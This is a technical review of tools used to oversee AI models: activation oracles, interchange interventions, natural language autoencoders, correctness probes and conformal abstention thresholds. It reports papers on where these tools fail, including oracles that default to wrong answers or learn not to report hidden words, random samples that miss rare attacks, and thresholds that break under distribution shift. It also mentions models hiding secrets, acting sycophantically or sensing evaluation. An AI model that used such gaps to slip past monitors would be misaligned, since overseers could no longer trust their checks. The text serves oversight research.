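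They tested this on Gemma 2 2B with prompts containing ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. The explanation was that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were connected. The explanation worked mainly when the question was about one of the first three statements or the last, and mostly failed for the six in between. If questions are equally common for all ten positions, both inputs ask about one of those four positions in 16% of pairs, so some swaps involving the other six must also have worked.

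A classifier that used only the statement's position selected a region with an IIA of 90%, while one that used SAE features selected a region with an IIA of 98%. Both figures come from new prompts built with the same template as the old ones.

The second example is less convincing. Li and colleagues looked for the part of an activation in Llama 3.1 8B that holds the language spoken in a city. The IIA was 14% overall but about 98% within two regions, one dominated by English-speaking cities and the other by Spanish-speaking ones. Most swaps within a region are between cities that share a language, and these should leave the output unchanged, so even a location with no influence on the output would score well. Li and colleagues conclude that the location captures a few coarse groups rather than language in general. A validity region is good evidence for an explanation only if the explanation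 predicts different outputs for different inputs within it, as it does for the four positions in the first example.

### Predicting whether the model's answer is correct

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, use causal explanations to predict errors by the model. They propose two methods:

- **Counterfactual simulation.** Suppose the model answers "Kenya" when asked for a city's country. Take the part of the activation that should hold the country and insert it into several stored prompts about other cities, which the model answered correctly. The score is the share of those runs that now output "Kenya". A low score suggests that the original answer depended on something else in the prompt.
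- **Value probing.** Train a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the same part of the activation, and use its highest class probability as the score. Huang and colleagues expect this to be low both between classes and outside the region that the classes occupy. The second expectation is doubtful, given how overconfident linear probes can be there.

They tested Llama 3 8B on five tasks: naming the recipient of a gift, judging whether a price lies in a range, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions, and obeying an instruction to feign ignorance of Harry Potter. For each task they made two changes that lowered the model's accuracy. The baselines were the model's own confidence and probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUROCs for five of the ten changes were:

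| Change | Model's confidence (best version) | Probe on last prompt token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Names in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Different example cities | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| A distracting multiple-choice option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Reworded Harry Potter question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

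Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten settings. Its advantage was smaller on familiar data, where a probe beat it on prices and the model's confidence beat it on multiple-choice questions. It also continued to perform well as the shift grew. When Huang and colleagues replaced example cities in Vietnam with ones in Suriname, the model's accuracy on countries fell from 89% to 72%. The best confidence score's AUROC fell from 0.933 to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation's went from 0.932 to 0.931.

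These numbers measure whether the model's answer is correct, not whether the explanation is valid. In Li and colleagues' list task, the model answered every tested prompt correctly, yet the positional explanation mostly failed for the middle statements, so the model must have found those answers in another way. Conversely, Huang and colleagues found locations in early layers where swaps worked very well but which predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes those values properly even when it makes a mistake later. An overseer therefore can't assume that a high correctness score supports the explanation of how the model reached its answer.

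### The cost of checking, and the classifier's own range

For each stored prompt, counterfactual simulation adds as much computation as generating the answer. In the price task, Huang and colleagues generated 98 tokens per answer. With 20 stored prompts, the simulation would take 1,960 runs of the network, on top of the 98 needed for the answer. They did not try it on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the computation required. Value probing takes no more computation than any other probe, but it was much less reliable than counterfactual simulation.

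Li and colleagues' approach does most of its computation before deployment. Testing every pair of 512 prompts in both directions takes 261,632 swaps, and doubling the number of prompts roughly quadruples that. During deployment, the classifier needs only the activation and its SAE features.

Someone also has to work out what the explanation predicts for each swap. This is easy when every prompt follows a template, but much harder for an agent's 20,000-token tool record. For multiple-choice questions, Huang and colleagues had only a partial explanation, which covered how the model selects an option but not how it works out the answer. Counterfactual simulation did little better than confidence on those questions.

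The region classifier also has a validity range, because it is a probe trained on particular data. If a prompt contained 20 statements instead of 10, the SAE-based classifier would still return an answer, but nobody has measured whether it would be right. Lim and colleagues cite earlier findings that SAE features do worse than ordinary activations on out-of-distribution tasks, so the classifier that did best on familiar prompts may not be the best on new ones. The region classifier was also trained only on prompts that the model answered correctly, and at run time nobody knows whether the model's answer is correct.

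Swaps are a better check on the classifier than a second classifier, which would have the same problem as the first, because swaps test the explanation directly. A company could take a random sample of new inputs that the classifier accepts and run swaps between them. Asiaee shows that this can require fairly few swaps, using confidence bounds that stay valid even if the tester looks at the results repeatedly and stops early. For the simplified digit network with 99% agreement, 64 swaps were enough to establish that agreement was at least 90%, and 252 to establish that it was at least 95%. A more conservative bound needed 1,141 and 6,888 swaps.

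Such a sample can reveal that an explanation has stopped working for most of a week's inputs, but it often misses rare failures. Asiaee's method can favour swaps that seem likely to fail, but it still draws the inputs at random. If 1% of the inputs were attacks, a random sample of 64 would contain no attacks 53% of the time.

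## Confidence scores for natural-language explanations of activations

Interchange interventions can only test an explanation that someone has already written down. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in prose, so its user can ask a question without first having an explanation to test. The answer is an ordinary sentence that doesn't indicate whether it is reliable.

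### Why an oracle always has an answer

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of the model they want to study. The copy's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens, one for each activation. At an early layer, they replace the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder with

h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is the activation from the model under study. The rescaling keeps the input at a length the oracle can handle, but it also discards the length of v, so an oracle, like nearest-neighbour distance on scaled activations, can't detect that an activation is unusually long.

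The training data consist of about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about a model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), such as what tone the assistant should use,
- yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive,
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations, which make up about 60% of the total.

Karvonen and colleagues did not train the oracle to express uncertainty, and they observe that it often answers when its confidence is low. A language model computes next-word probabilities for any input, and fine-tuning has taught this one to continue with something that looks like an answer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an answer rate of at least 99.9% for oracles on two models, but the same oracles scored only 0.42 and 0.50 out of 1 on questions about the text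 that produced the activations.

### Five confidence scores on one task

In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) looked for a number that separates an oracle's right answers from its wrong ones. They used 20 copies of a model, each fine-tuned to give hints about one secret word without ever writing it. They gave a copy a prompt such as "Hint me", stored the activations of the last ten tokens, and asked the oracle for the secret word. The 20 words, 100 prompts and three ways of asking produced 6,000 samples per oracle for each method.

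They compared five sources of confidence:

- **Answer probability.** The oracle writes its most likely answer, and the confidence is the probability of the tokens in the answer word.
- **Agreement.** The oracle answers 20 times with some randomness, and the confidence is the share of samples that give the most common answer.
- **Stated number.** After answering, the oracle rates its confidence from 0 to 100.
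- **Scored labels.** The oracle gets the same question with five permitted replies, from "very low" to "very high", and the confidence is the probability it assigns to "very high".
- **Listed candidates.** The user supplies the 20 possible words, and the oracle's probability for each is rescaled so that they sum to 1. The highest is both the answer and the confidence.

To measure calibration, Torrielli and colleagues sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. An oracle with 100% confidence in every answer and 22% accuracy has a calibration error of 0.78. Each cell below gives accuracy, calibration error and the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

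| Confidence from | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 41.4% / 0.255 / 0.840 | 23.4% / 0.131 / 0.835 | 21.7% / 0.037 / 0.666 | 43.3% / 0.151 / 0.905 |
| Agreement (temperature 1.0) | 40.2% / 0.057 / 0.829 | 22.5% / 0.147 / 0.851 | 21.9% / 0.177 / 0.724 | 42.9% / 0.134 / 0.887 |
| Stated number | 41.4% / 0.582 / 0.516 | 23.4% / 0.753 / 0.404 | 21.7% / 0.783 / 0.500 | 43.3% / 0.562 / 0.531 |
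| Scored labels | 41.4% / 0.425 / 0.812 | 23.2% / 0.069 / 0.778 | 21.7% / 0.181 / 0.635 | 43.3% / 0.088 / 0.813 |
| Listed candidates | 64.6% / 0.078 / 0.940 | 53.3% / 0.080 / 0.936 | 59.0% / 0.090 / 0.922 | 55.0% / 0.131 / 0.959 |

The oracles' stated confidence numbers were not a usable guide to whether their answers were right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle's numbers were higher on average for wrong answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports a related problem in ordinary language models, whose stated confidence predicts whether they will stick with an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Scoring the five confidence labels recovered some signal from the oracles. "Very high" was the most likely label on nearly every sample, but the amount of probability on the other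 four labels was informative.

### What a list of candidates adds

Listing the candidates gave the best AUROC on all four oracles and more than doubled accuracy on two. On each oracle, at least 90% of the most confident half of answers were correct. Of the wrong free-text answers, 98–100% named none of the 20 words and gave something generic instead, such as "secret" or "password", often taken from the question. Torrielli and colleagues scored the candidates on those same samples and found the right word 32–48% of the time, so the oracle had extracted more information than its written answer contained.

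This confidence is only meaningful if the right answer is on the list. Suppose the hidden word is "tree", which isn't among the 20, and the oracle gives "leaf" a probability of 0.002 and the other 19 words a combined 0.0005. After rescaling, "leaf" gets 0.002/0.0025, or 80%. The small total of 0.0025 isn't a reliable warning, because the total can also be small when the top word is right.

Some audit questions avoid this problem because they have few possible answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. The experimenters compare the oracle's scores for the two words and ask in both orders, in case the oracle favours whichever option comes last.

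### Agreement between samples

For free text, Torrielli and colleagues recommend measuring confidence by the agreement between sampled answers. The best sampling temperature, which sets how random the answers are, depended on the oracle. It ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 and gave calibration errors between 0.040 and 0.117. When no labelled examples are available to choose a temperature, they suggest 1.0, because its worst error across the four oracles (0.177) was lower than the worst for answer probability or scored labels. A temperature of 1.3 had a lower worst error in their results (0.125), but this is only known in hindsight. Ten samples gave most of the benefit.

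In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) used agreement between samples to decide which answers to keep on the same kind of task. Single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of cases. Out of 1,000 cases, this filter would reduce wrong answers from 534 to about 11 and right answers from 466 to about 183.

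### Tasks closer to oversight

The secret-word task suits oracles fairly well. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the released Qwen 3 oracles on tasks more like real oversight, and three of them went badly:

- **Predicting a number.** The target model was about to answer an arithmetic problem without writing any reasoning. The oracle gave "10" and "12" again and again, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369.
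- **Detecting sycophancy.** The target model had changed its answer to suit the user and then rationalised the change without mentioning the user. The oracle's AUROC for recognising this was 0.60 at best.
- **Noticing missing information.** The target model worked on puzzles that lacked a key fact. The oracle never identified the missing fact in 54 attempts, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing.

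The sycophancy result is less certain than it looks. With ten sycophantic and ten ordinary responses, an AUROC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.13. Bauer and colleagues also found that Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On their version of the task, the original oracle's written answers were right 50% of the time, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83, so the oracle had picked up the sycophancy even though its written answers didn't show it.

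The oracles did better on tasks resembling their training. They predicted neighbouring tokens in a chain of reasoning more accurately than a language model that was given only the text of the same tokens. In a test of only 15 questions, an oracle chose the correct reason, out of four, why a model was about to change course 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a model with only the text. An oracle also identified a slight push towards talking like a pirate before another model could detect any change in the output.

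### Right answers that don't come from reading the activations

Jakkli and colleagues describe two ways an oracle can look better than it is. The first is text inversion, where the oracle reconstructs the words near the activation and answers from those. It should be good at this, since most of its training is predicting nearby tokens. To test for text inversion, they edited a model's earlier reasoning so that the model would backtrack for a different reason, but kept the tokens whose activations the oracle read the same. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, and in all 8 it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens.

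Text inversion can also invalidate a benchmark. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on six sets of factual questions, giving it the original text and the question but no activations. The model averaged 0.64, the same score as a version trained to read activations.

The second is background knowledge. An oracle fine-tuned from Qwen has learned the same facts as the Qwen model it examines. Jakkli and colleagues asked whether Qwen was hiding information about three topics censored in China. The oracle detected the censorship in 5 of 9 attempts with activations and in 7 of 9 without them.

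Running the oracle without activations is a cheap control, and the authors recommend it as a standard check in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the workshop version of their study. Torrielli and colleagues' task has the control built in. Without activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 secret words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time. The control does not rule out text inversion, which needs the activations. For that, one can compare the oracle with a model that reads only the text, or keep the tokens fixed and change what came before them. When Jakkli and colleagues did the latter with the incomplete puzzles, the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 pairs. (This assumes that the activations of a few neutral words reflect the missing fact, which a probe could check.)

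### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

Agreement measures how concentrated an oracle's answers are across repeated samples. It works as a warning if unreadable activations scatter the answers, but fails if they make the oracle fall back on a default answer. An oracle with a 90% chance of answering "10" to every arithmetic problem will produce about 18 matching samples out of 20 on each one. Defaulting to "No" would also produce high agreement.

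Errors can also be specific to one subject. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a word, expecting the oracles to become specialists in finding it. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret and 71% for oracles trained on models with other secrets. Probes could still find the word inside the failing oracle, so it had learned not to report information it had received. A company that trains an oracle on a model with an unknown hidden behaviour might therefore make the oracle worse at finding that behaviour. Agreement between samples might not reveal this, since they all come from the same oracle.

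The no-activation control could help here too. If "10" has a probability of 90% with the activations and 88% without them, the agreement comes almost entirely from the question. A company could also check how often an answer appears for models known not to have the secret. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that for Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models that were hiding some other word. These comparisons identify answers that don't depend on the activation, but not cases where the activation changes the answer to another wrong one.

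### Rebuilding the activation from the explanation

A natural language autoencoder has a built-in confidence score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method at Anthropic. One model describes an activation in words, a second rebuilds the activation from the description, and the two train together to reduce the reconstruction error. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that auditors commonly use the method on models before release, including Claude Opus 4.8.

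The reconstruction error measures the description as a whole and barely changes when a single claim is changed. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced specific claims in a released autoencoder's descriptions with false ones, one at a time. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. Dingeto treats this figure as a lower bound because the test misses some claims that do matter.

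*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026) compared descriptions of activations with the text that had produced the activations. For all four released autoencoders tested, the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims in the descriptions. Some of those claims could still be true of the model's internal state, which need not match the text. But when Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three models, the share of contradicted or unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved, so a user who treated low reconstruction error as a sign of truth would have been misled. The descriptions were still informative, because another model could use them to pick the true continuation of the text out of ten options at least 96% of the time.

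Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding true ones in a short final stage of training. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which makes them harder to disprove but less useful.

### Taking a calibration to a new task

Labelled examples can correct a badly scaled confidence score. Torrielli and colleagues fitted a logistic curve that converts answer probability into a calibrated confidence. In one test, the fitting and test samples came from the same 20 secret words. In the other, they fitted the curve on ten of the words and tested it on the remaining ten.

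| Oracle | Calibration error, same words: before → after | Calibration error, new words: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.258 → 0.018 | 0.172 → 0.128 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.138 → 0.030 | 0.142 → 0.030 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.046 → 0.026 | 0.072 → 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.152 → 0.021 | 0.184 → 0.040 |

The correction always worked on the same words. On new words, it worked well for the two larger oracles, helped Qwen3-8B only a little and made Gemma-2-9B worse. Some words were much harder than others. With agreement at temperature 1.0, the Qwen3-8B oracle was right 83% of the time for "moon" and 12% for "rock".

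A change in difficulty alone can make a calibration wrong, even if the score separates right from wrong answers as well as before. If an oracle is right half the time on the labelled task, and right answers are four times as likely as wrong ones to reach high agreement, then 80% of high-agreement answers are right. On a harder task where the oracle is right 20% of the time, the same ratio means that only 50% of high-agreement answers are right. Conformal calibration, which uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a guarantee, also depends on new cases resembling the labelled ones.

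All of this evidence comes from testing new words within a single task, and all four oracles used Karvonen and colleagues' training recipe. Moving from secret words to sycophancy or hidden objectives changes the question, the relevant activations and how the oracle tends to answer, so there is little reason to expect the calibration to hold. Someone looking for an unknown objective also has no candidates to list and no labelled examples. For that case, Torrielli and colleagues suggest using answer probability or agreement only to decide which answers to check by hand first. Even on the secret-word task, the weakest oracle gave the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one in a third of the pairs compared.

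## Deciding when to abstain: selective prediction and conformal thresholds

In selective prediction, a tool answers when its confidence score passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. The score affects oversight only once someone sets that threshold. The choice of score determines how good the trade-off between answering more often and making fewer errors can be, and the threshold determines where on that trade-off the tool operates.

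### Error rate against answer rate

Suppose a tool answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 16 of them wrong. Its answer rate is 80%, and the error rate among its answers is 16/800, or 2%. If it would have made 60 errors by answering all 1,000, abstaining avoided 44 errors but also withheld 156 correct answers. Abstaining on 200 inputs at random would have left the error rate at about 6%, while a confidence score that ranked every error below every correct answer would have reduced the error rate to zero.

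Moving the threshold traces a curve of error rate against answer rate. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average error rate over all answer rates. For example, if the third and fifth most confident of five answers are wrong, the error rate is 0 after one or two answers, then 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, for an average of 0.197. The best possible order puts both errors last and averages 0.13.

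Only the order of the scores affects this curve. A score that gives every input the tool's overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated but useless for abstention, as Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, likewise argues that calibration alone can't fix a bad ranking.

The error rate can also be misleading when the cases that matter are rare. If 20 of 1,000 chats are dangerous, a probe that labels every chat harmless has an answer rate of 100% and an error rate of 2%. A company that uses a probe for oversight should therefore count errors on dangerous and harmless chats separately.

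### Output entropy and correctness probes

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, compared two kinds of score for deciding whether a language model should answer a factual question. Semantic entropy measures disagreement between sampled answers. The model answers several times, a program groups answers with the same meaning, and the entropy is zero if they all fall into one group. The other score comes from a probe trained on the prompt's activations to predict whether the model's answer will be correct. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the AUROCs for separating wrong answers from right ones were:

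| Model | Correctness probe | Semantic entropy | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.888 | 0.844 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.884 | 0.51 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.750 | 0.823 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.34 |

Neither score was best for every model. Qwen often gave the same wrong answer every time, so many of its right and wrong answers shared an entropy of zero, and no entropy threshold can separate them. If 300 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 45 of those are wrong, the strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts all 300, with an error rate of 15%.

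Phillips and colleagues combined the two scores with a logistic regression, which improved both the ranking and the error–answer curve in most of their comparisons. The gain was clearest for Ministral on biomedical questions. With semantic entropy alone, the error rate stayed above 15% unless the model answered very few questions, so a threshold tuned for a stricter target missed it by a wide margin. Adding the probe brought the error rate much closer to the target. On the hardest set of medical questions, however, adding the probe did not reliably help meet the target. The experiments covered only short answers from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

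### The path through the layers

Most probes read an activation at one layer, but two activations can reach similar places by different routes. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, a component that adds a vector to the activation. Eusebi and colleagues treat these additions as steps along a path and describe the path by features such as the size of each step, whether it reverses earlier ones, and how directly the path reaches its end. For example, steps of (3, 0) and (0, 4) cover a distance of 7 but end only 5 from the start, so the path's directness is 5/7, or 0.71. If the second step were (−3, 0), the directness would be 0 because the path would end where it started.

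A sparse linear probe that combined these features with the model's output probability ranked errors better than the probability alone in 41 of 45 combinations of model and dataset. With Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, the error rate averaged over all answer rates fell from 50.5% to 28.7%. The gains were small where the probability already worked well. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled errors from the same dataset, while the output probability needs no labels.

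The path features sometimes missed information in the activations. On a summarisation task with Llama 3.1 8B, they reduced the average error rate from 42.2% to 21.1%, but a larger probe on the full activations reduced it to 13.0%. When Eusebi and colleagues left one dataset out of training and tested on it, the path probe beat the output probability in only some cases. Like the truth probes of Azizian and colleagues, it seems to learn partly task-specific signs of error.

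### Probes with a distribution over their weights

An ordinary probe has one list of weights, even if many other lists would fit its training data about as well. A Bayesian probe keeps a probability distribution over the weights instead. If that distribution is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance S, a standard approximation for the averaged probability is

p ≈ σ(μ·h / √(1 + (π/8)·hᵀSh))

The denominator grows when h lies in a direction where the weights are uncertain. In the earlier two-coordinate example, let μ = (1, 0) and give each weight a variance of 0.1:

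| Activation | Ordinary probe | Bayesian probe |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), a typical dangerous chat | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| (0, 0), between the clusters | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (2, 30), far out at right angles to w | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| (8, 0), far out along w | 0.9997 | 0.986 |

The Bayesian probe is no longer confident at (2, 30), where μ·h is 2 with a standard deviation of 9.5. At (8, 0) it is less confident than before, but still more confident than on the training chats. Moving further along w would raise the probability toward a limit of 0.994. A company that abstains below 0.8 would therefore catch the overconfident case at (2, 30) but miss the one at (8, 0).

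The points (0, 0) and (2, 30) both get a probability near one half, but for different reasons. All plausible weights give 0.5 at (0, 0), so the uncertainty there is aleatory, and more training data of the same kind wouldn't reduce it. At (2, 30), plausible weights give very different probabilities. This uncertainty is epistemic, and labelled examples from that region would reduce it. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (2023) builds a distribution over classifiers to measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately, using only the model's activations.

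A Bayesian probe can become overconfident again as training data accumulate, because S shrinks towards zero. Marković, Heins and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate*, prevent this by adding a little variance to the weights after each batch. They trained such probes on the features of a large image model and set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. At that threshold, the probes accepted fewer unfamiliar images than the better of two other methods, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.2. These results measure how well image classifiers detect unfamiliar images, so they are only indirect evidence about errors by probes on language models.

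### Deriving the conformal threshold

Split conformal prediction turns any score into a threshold with a guaranteed rate of false warnings, provided that new inputs resemble a set of calibration inputs. Suppose the company wants a validity score to reject no more than 1% of ordinary harmless chats. It does the following:

1. Collect 999 harmless chats that played no part in building the probe or the score.
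2. Compute the score of each and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Set the threshold at the 990th smallest.
4. Abstain on any new input whose score exceeds the threshold.

We can see why this works by adding the score of one new harmless chat, which makes 1,000 scores in total. If the new chat is just like the others and no two scores are equal, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It exceeds the 990th smallest calibration score only if its rank is between 991 and 1,000, which has a probability of 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Ties can only lower this probability.

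In general, with n calibration scores and a target rate of α, the threshold is the

⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here that is 0.99 × 1,000 = 990. With fewer than 99 scores, the formula asks for a rank that does not exist, so a 1% guarantee would require never abstaining.

The derivation doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve or that they are informative. If the company replaced the validity score with a random number, the threshold would still reject 1% of harmless chats, but it would also reject only 1% of everything else, including the inputs on which the probe is wrong.

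The same argument gives prediction sets. The company scores each possible answer by 1 minus its probability, calibrates the threshold on the scores of the correct answers, and keeps every answer whose score is at or below the threshold. The set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α, a guarantee called conformal coverage. A tool can then respond when the set contains exactly one answer and abstain otherwise.

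### Exchangeability, and what the guarantee averages over

Treating every rank as equally likely requires exchangeability, which means that all orderings of the 1,000 scores are equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If new chats tend to score higher than the calibration chats, the new score has more than a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten.

Exchangeability can fail even if users' behaviour hasn't changed, because scores on the data used to fit a tool are often lower than scores on new data of the same kind. This may be why Yang and colleagues' guard model, whose threshold was set using its own training prompts, raised more false alarms than intended.

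The 1% rejection rate is an average over inputs. Suppose 95% of harmless chats are in English and 5% are in Finnish. If the threshold rejects 0.5% of the English chats and 10.5% of the Finnish ones, the overall rate is still 1%. Separate thresholds for each language would fix this imbalance, but the company would need at least 99 harmless Finnish chats and would have to know in advance that language mattered.

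Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, give a more extreme example from multiple-choice questions. Their prediction sets contained the correct answer for 90% of questions overall, but for only 13% of questions in the tenth where the model gave the correct answer the least probability. They also cite a proof that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the distribution.

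The guarantee also averages over the choice of calibration data. If the company drew many samples of 999 chats and set a threshold from each, the actual false alarm rates would average 1%, but about 7% of the thresholds would have a rate above 1.5%. The company can't tell from the calibration scores alone whether its own threshold is one of these.

### Bounding the errors among answers

A tool with 90% conformal coverage can be wrong more than 10% of the time when it gives a single answer, because coverage also counts the inputs for which it lists several options. Suppose it gives one option for 400 of 1,000 inputs and lists every option for the other 600. Those 600 sets always contain the right answer, so all 100 failures that 90% coverage allows could fall among the 400, an error rate of 25%.

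*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) instead controls the error rate among answers directly. For each candidate threshold, the method counts the answers and errors in a labelled calibration set and computes an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. It then selects the loosest threshold whose bound is below the target.

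For the tool with 16 errors in 800 answers, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence is about 3.0%. Hoeffding's simpler bound is 2% + √(ln 20/1,600), or 6.3%. An observed error rate of 2% therefore isn't enough to certify a 2% target, which would allow at most 9 errors in 800 answers under the exact bound. Trying several thresholds requires higher confidence for each bound, because each threshold gives another chance of a lucky result. With 20 candidates, each bound must hold with 99.75% confidence, which raises the exact bound to about 3.8%.

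The proof requires the company to fix the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration results. Dong and Shinnou's printed algorithm instead tries every calibration score as a threshold and doesn't adjust the confidence level, so their theorem doesn't cover it.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, try to get both guarantees from one threshold. They apply the conformal formula to a model's uncertainty, which guarantees how often it will answer, and then use Bayes' rule:

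P(correct | answers) = P(answers | correct) · P(correct) / P(answers)

For example, suppose a model would get 60% of questions right. If it answers 70% of all questions, including 90% of those it would get right, its accuracy when it answers is 0.9 × 0.6/0.7 = 77%. To get a guaranteed minimum for this accuracy, Xu and colleagues use the accuracy on the calibration questions as P(correct). With 200 calibration questions, that estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points in this example, so the guarantee on correctness is approximate. Their best score, which also uses changes in the activations from layer to layer, gave an average accuracy of 75% on the questions the model answered across six datasets.

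### Conformal probes

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, applied selective prediction to probes. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to write out its reasoning before choosing between two answers, and trained a linear probe to predict its choice from the activation of the prompt's last token at layer 18 of 32. If the probe was confident enough, the system returned the probe's prediction and skipped the reasoning. Otherwise, the model wrote out its reasoning and then answered.

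They measured consistency, the share of the probe's predictions that matched what the model went on to do, and aimed for 90%:

| Behaviour to predict | Share of inputs on which the probe answered | Consistency when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers, eight datasets | 37% on average | Close to 90% |
| Declining an unanswerable question | 15% and 44% on two datasets | Over 90% |
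| Refusing a malicious request | 83% | Over 90% |
| Breaking a required JSON format | Over 8% on two datasets, none on a third | At least 84% |
| Giving an answer with low confidence | Typically about 4% | High |

Across 27 classification datasets, using the probes reduced the cost of running the model by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. Abstention made the probes usable on tasks where they were often wrong, mainly because they answered less often.

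Ashok and May describe their error guarantee as provable, but they didn't use the conformal threshold. They chose the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of the probe's validation predictions were right, without allowing for chance. If 9 of 90 confident predictions were wrong, for example, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate would be about 17%. The 84% consistency on JSON formatting is therefore unsurprising.

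A probe that predicts what a model will do may still fail to predict whether the model is right. Ashok and May trained probes to predict when a model would answer the multiple-choice questions incorrectly, but the probes did little better than chance. Phillips and colleagues' correctness probes did much better on open-ended questions, so how well a probe predicts correctness depends on the task.

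Ashok and May also trained and calibrated probes on all but one of a task's datasets and tested them on the one left out. On average, the computation needed to run the model fell by 81% and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. On familiar data, computation fell by 65% and accuracy rose by 0.5 points. The two averages cover different sets of datasets, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the probes abstained more on unfamiliar data.

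### Outside the calibration distribution

A conformal threshold's guarantee applies only to inputs from the calibration distribution, but a company wants the warning mainly for inputs outside it. The company's guarantee limits false warnings to 1% on chats like the 999 it collected. When the company starts applying the probe to tool records, the guarantee doesn't set a minimum share of records that will trigger a warning or a maximum error rate on the rest.

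Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, measured how abstention rules perform in this situation. They had two sizes of Qwen3 choose from lists of options, then changed the task in nine ways, such as moving to banking queries with 77 possible categories or adding a misleading option. Three training runs for each change gave 27 tests per model. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among the questions the model answered. Each cell below gives the result for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, then the 4-billion-parameter one.

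| Rule for answering | Answer rate | Error rate among answers | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conformal set contains one option | 54% / 74% | 24.5% / 12.1% | 14 / 9 |
| The highest probability passes a certified threshold | 43% / 56% | 16.0% / 7.7% | 15 / 5 |
| A learned uncertainty score passes a certified threshold | 38% / 56% | 6.4% / 4.8% | 5 / 3 |

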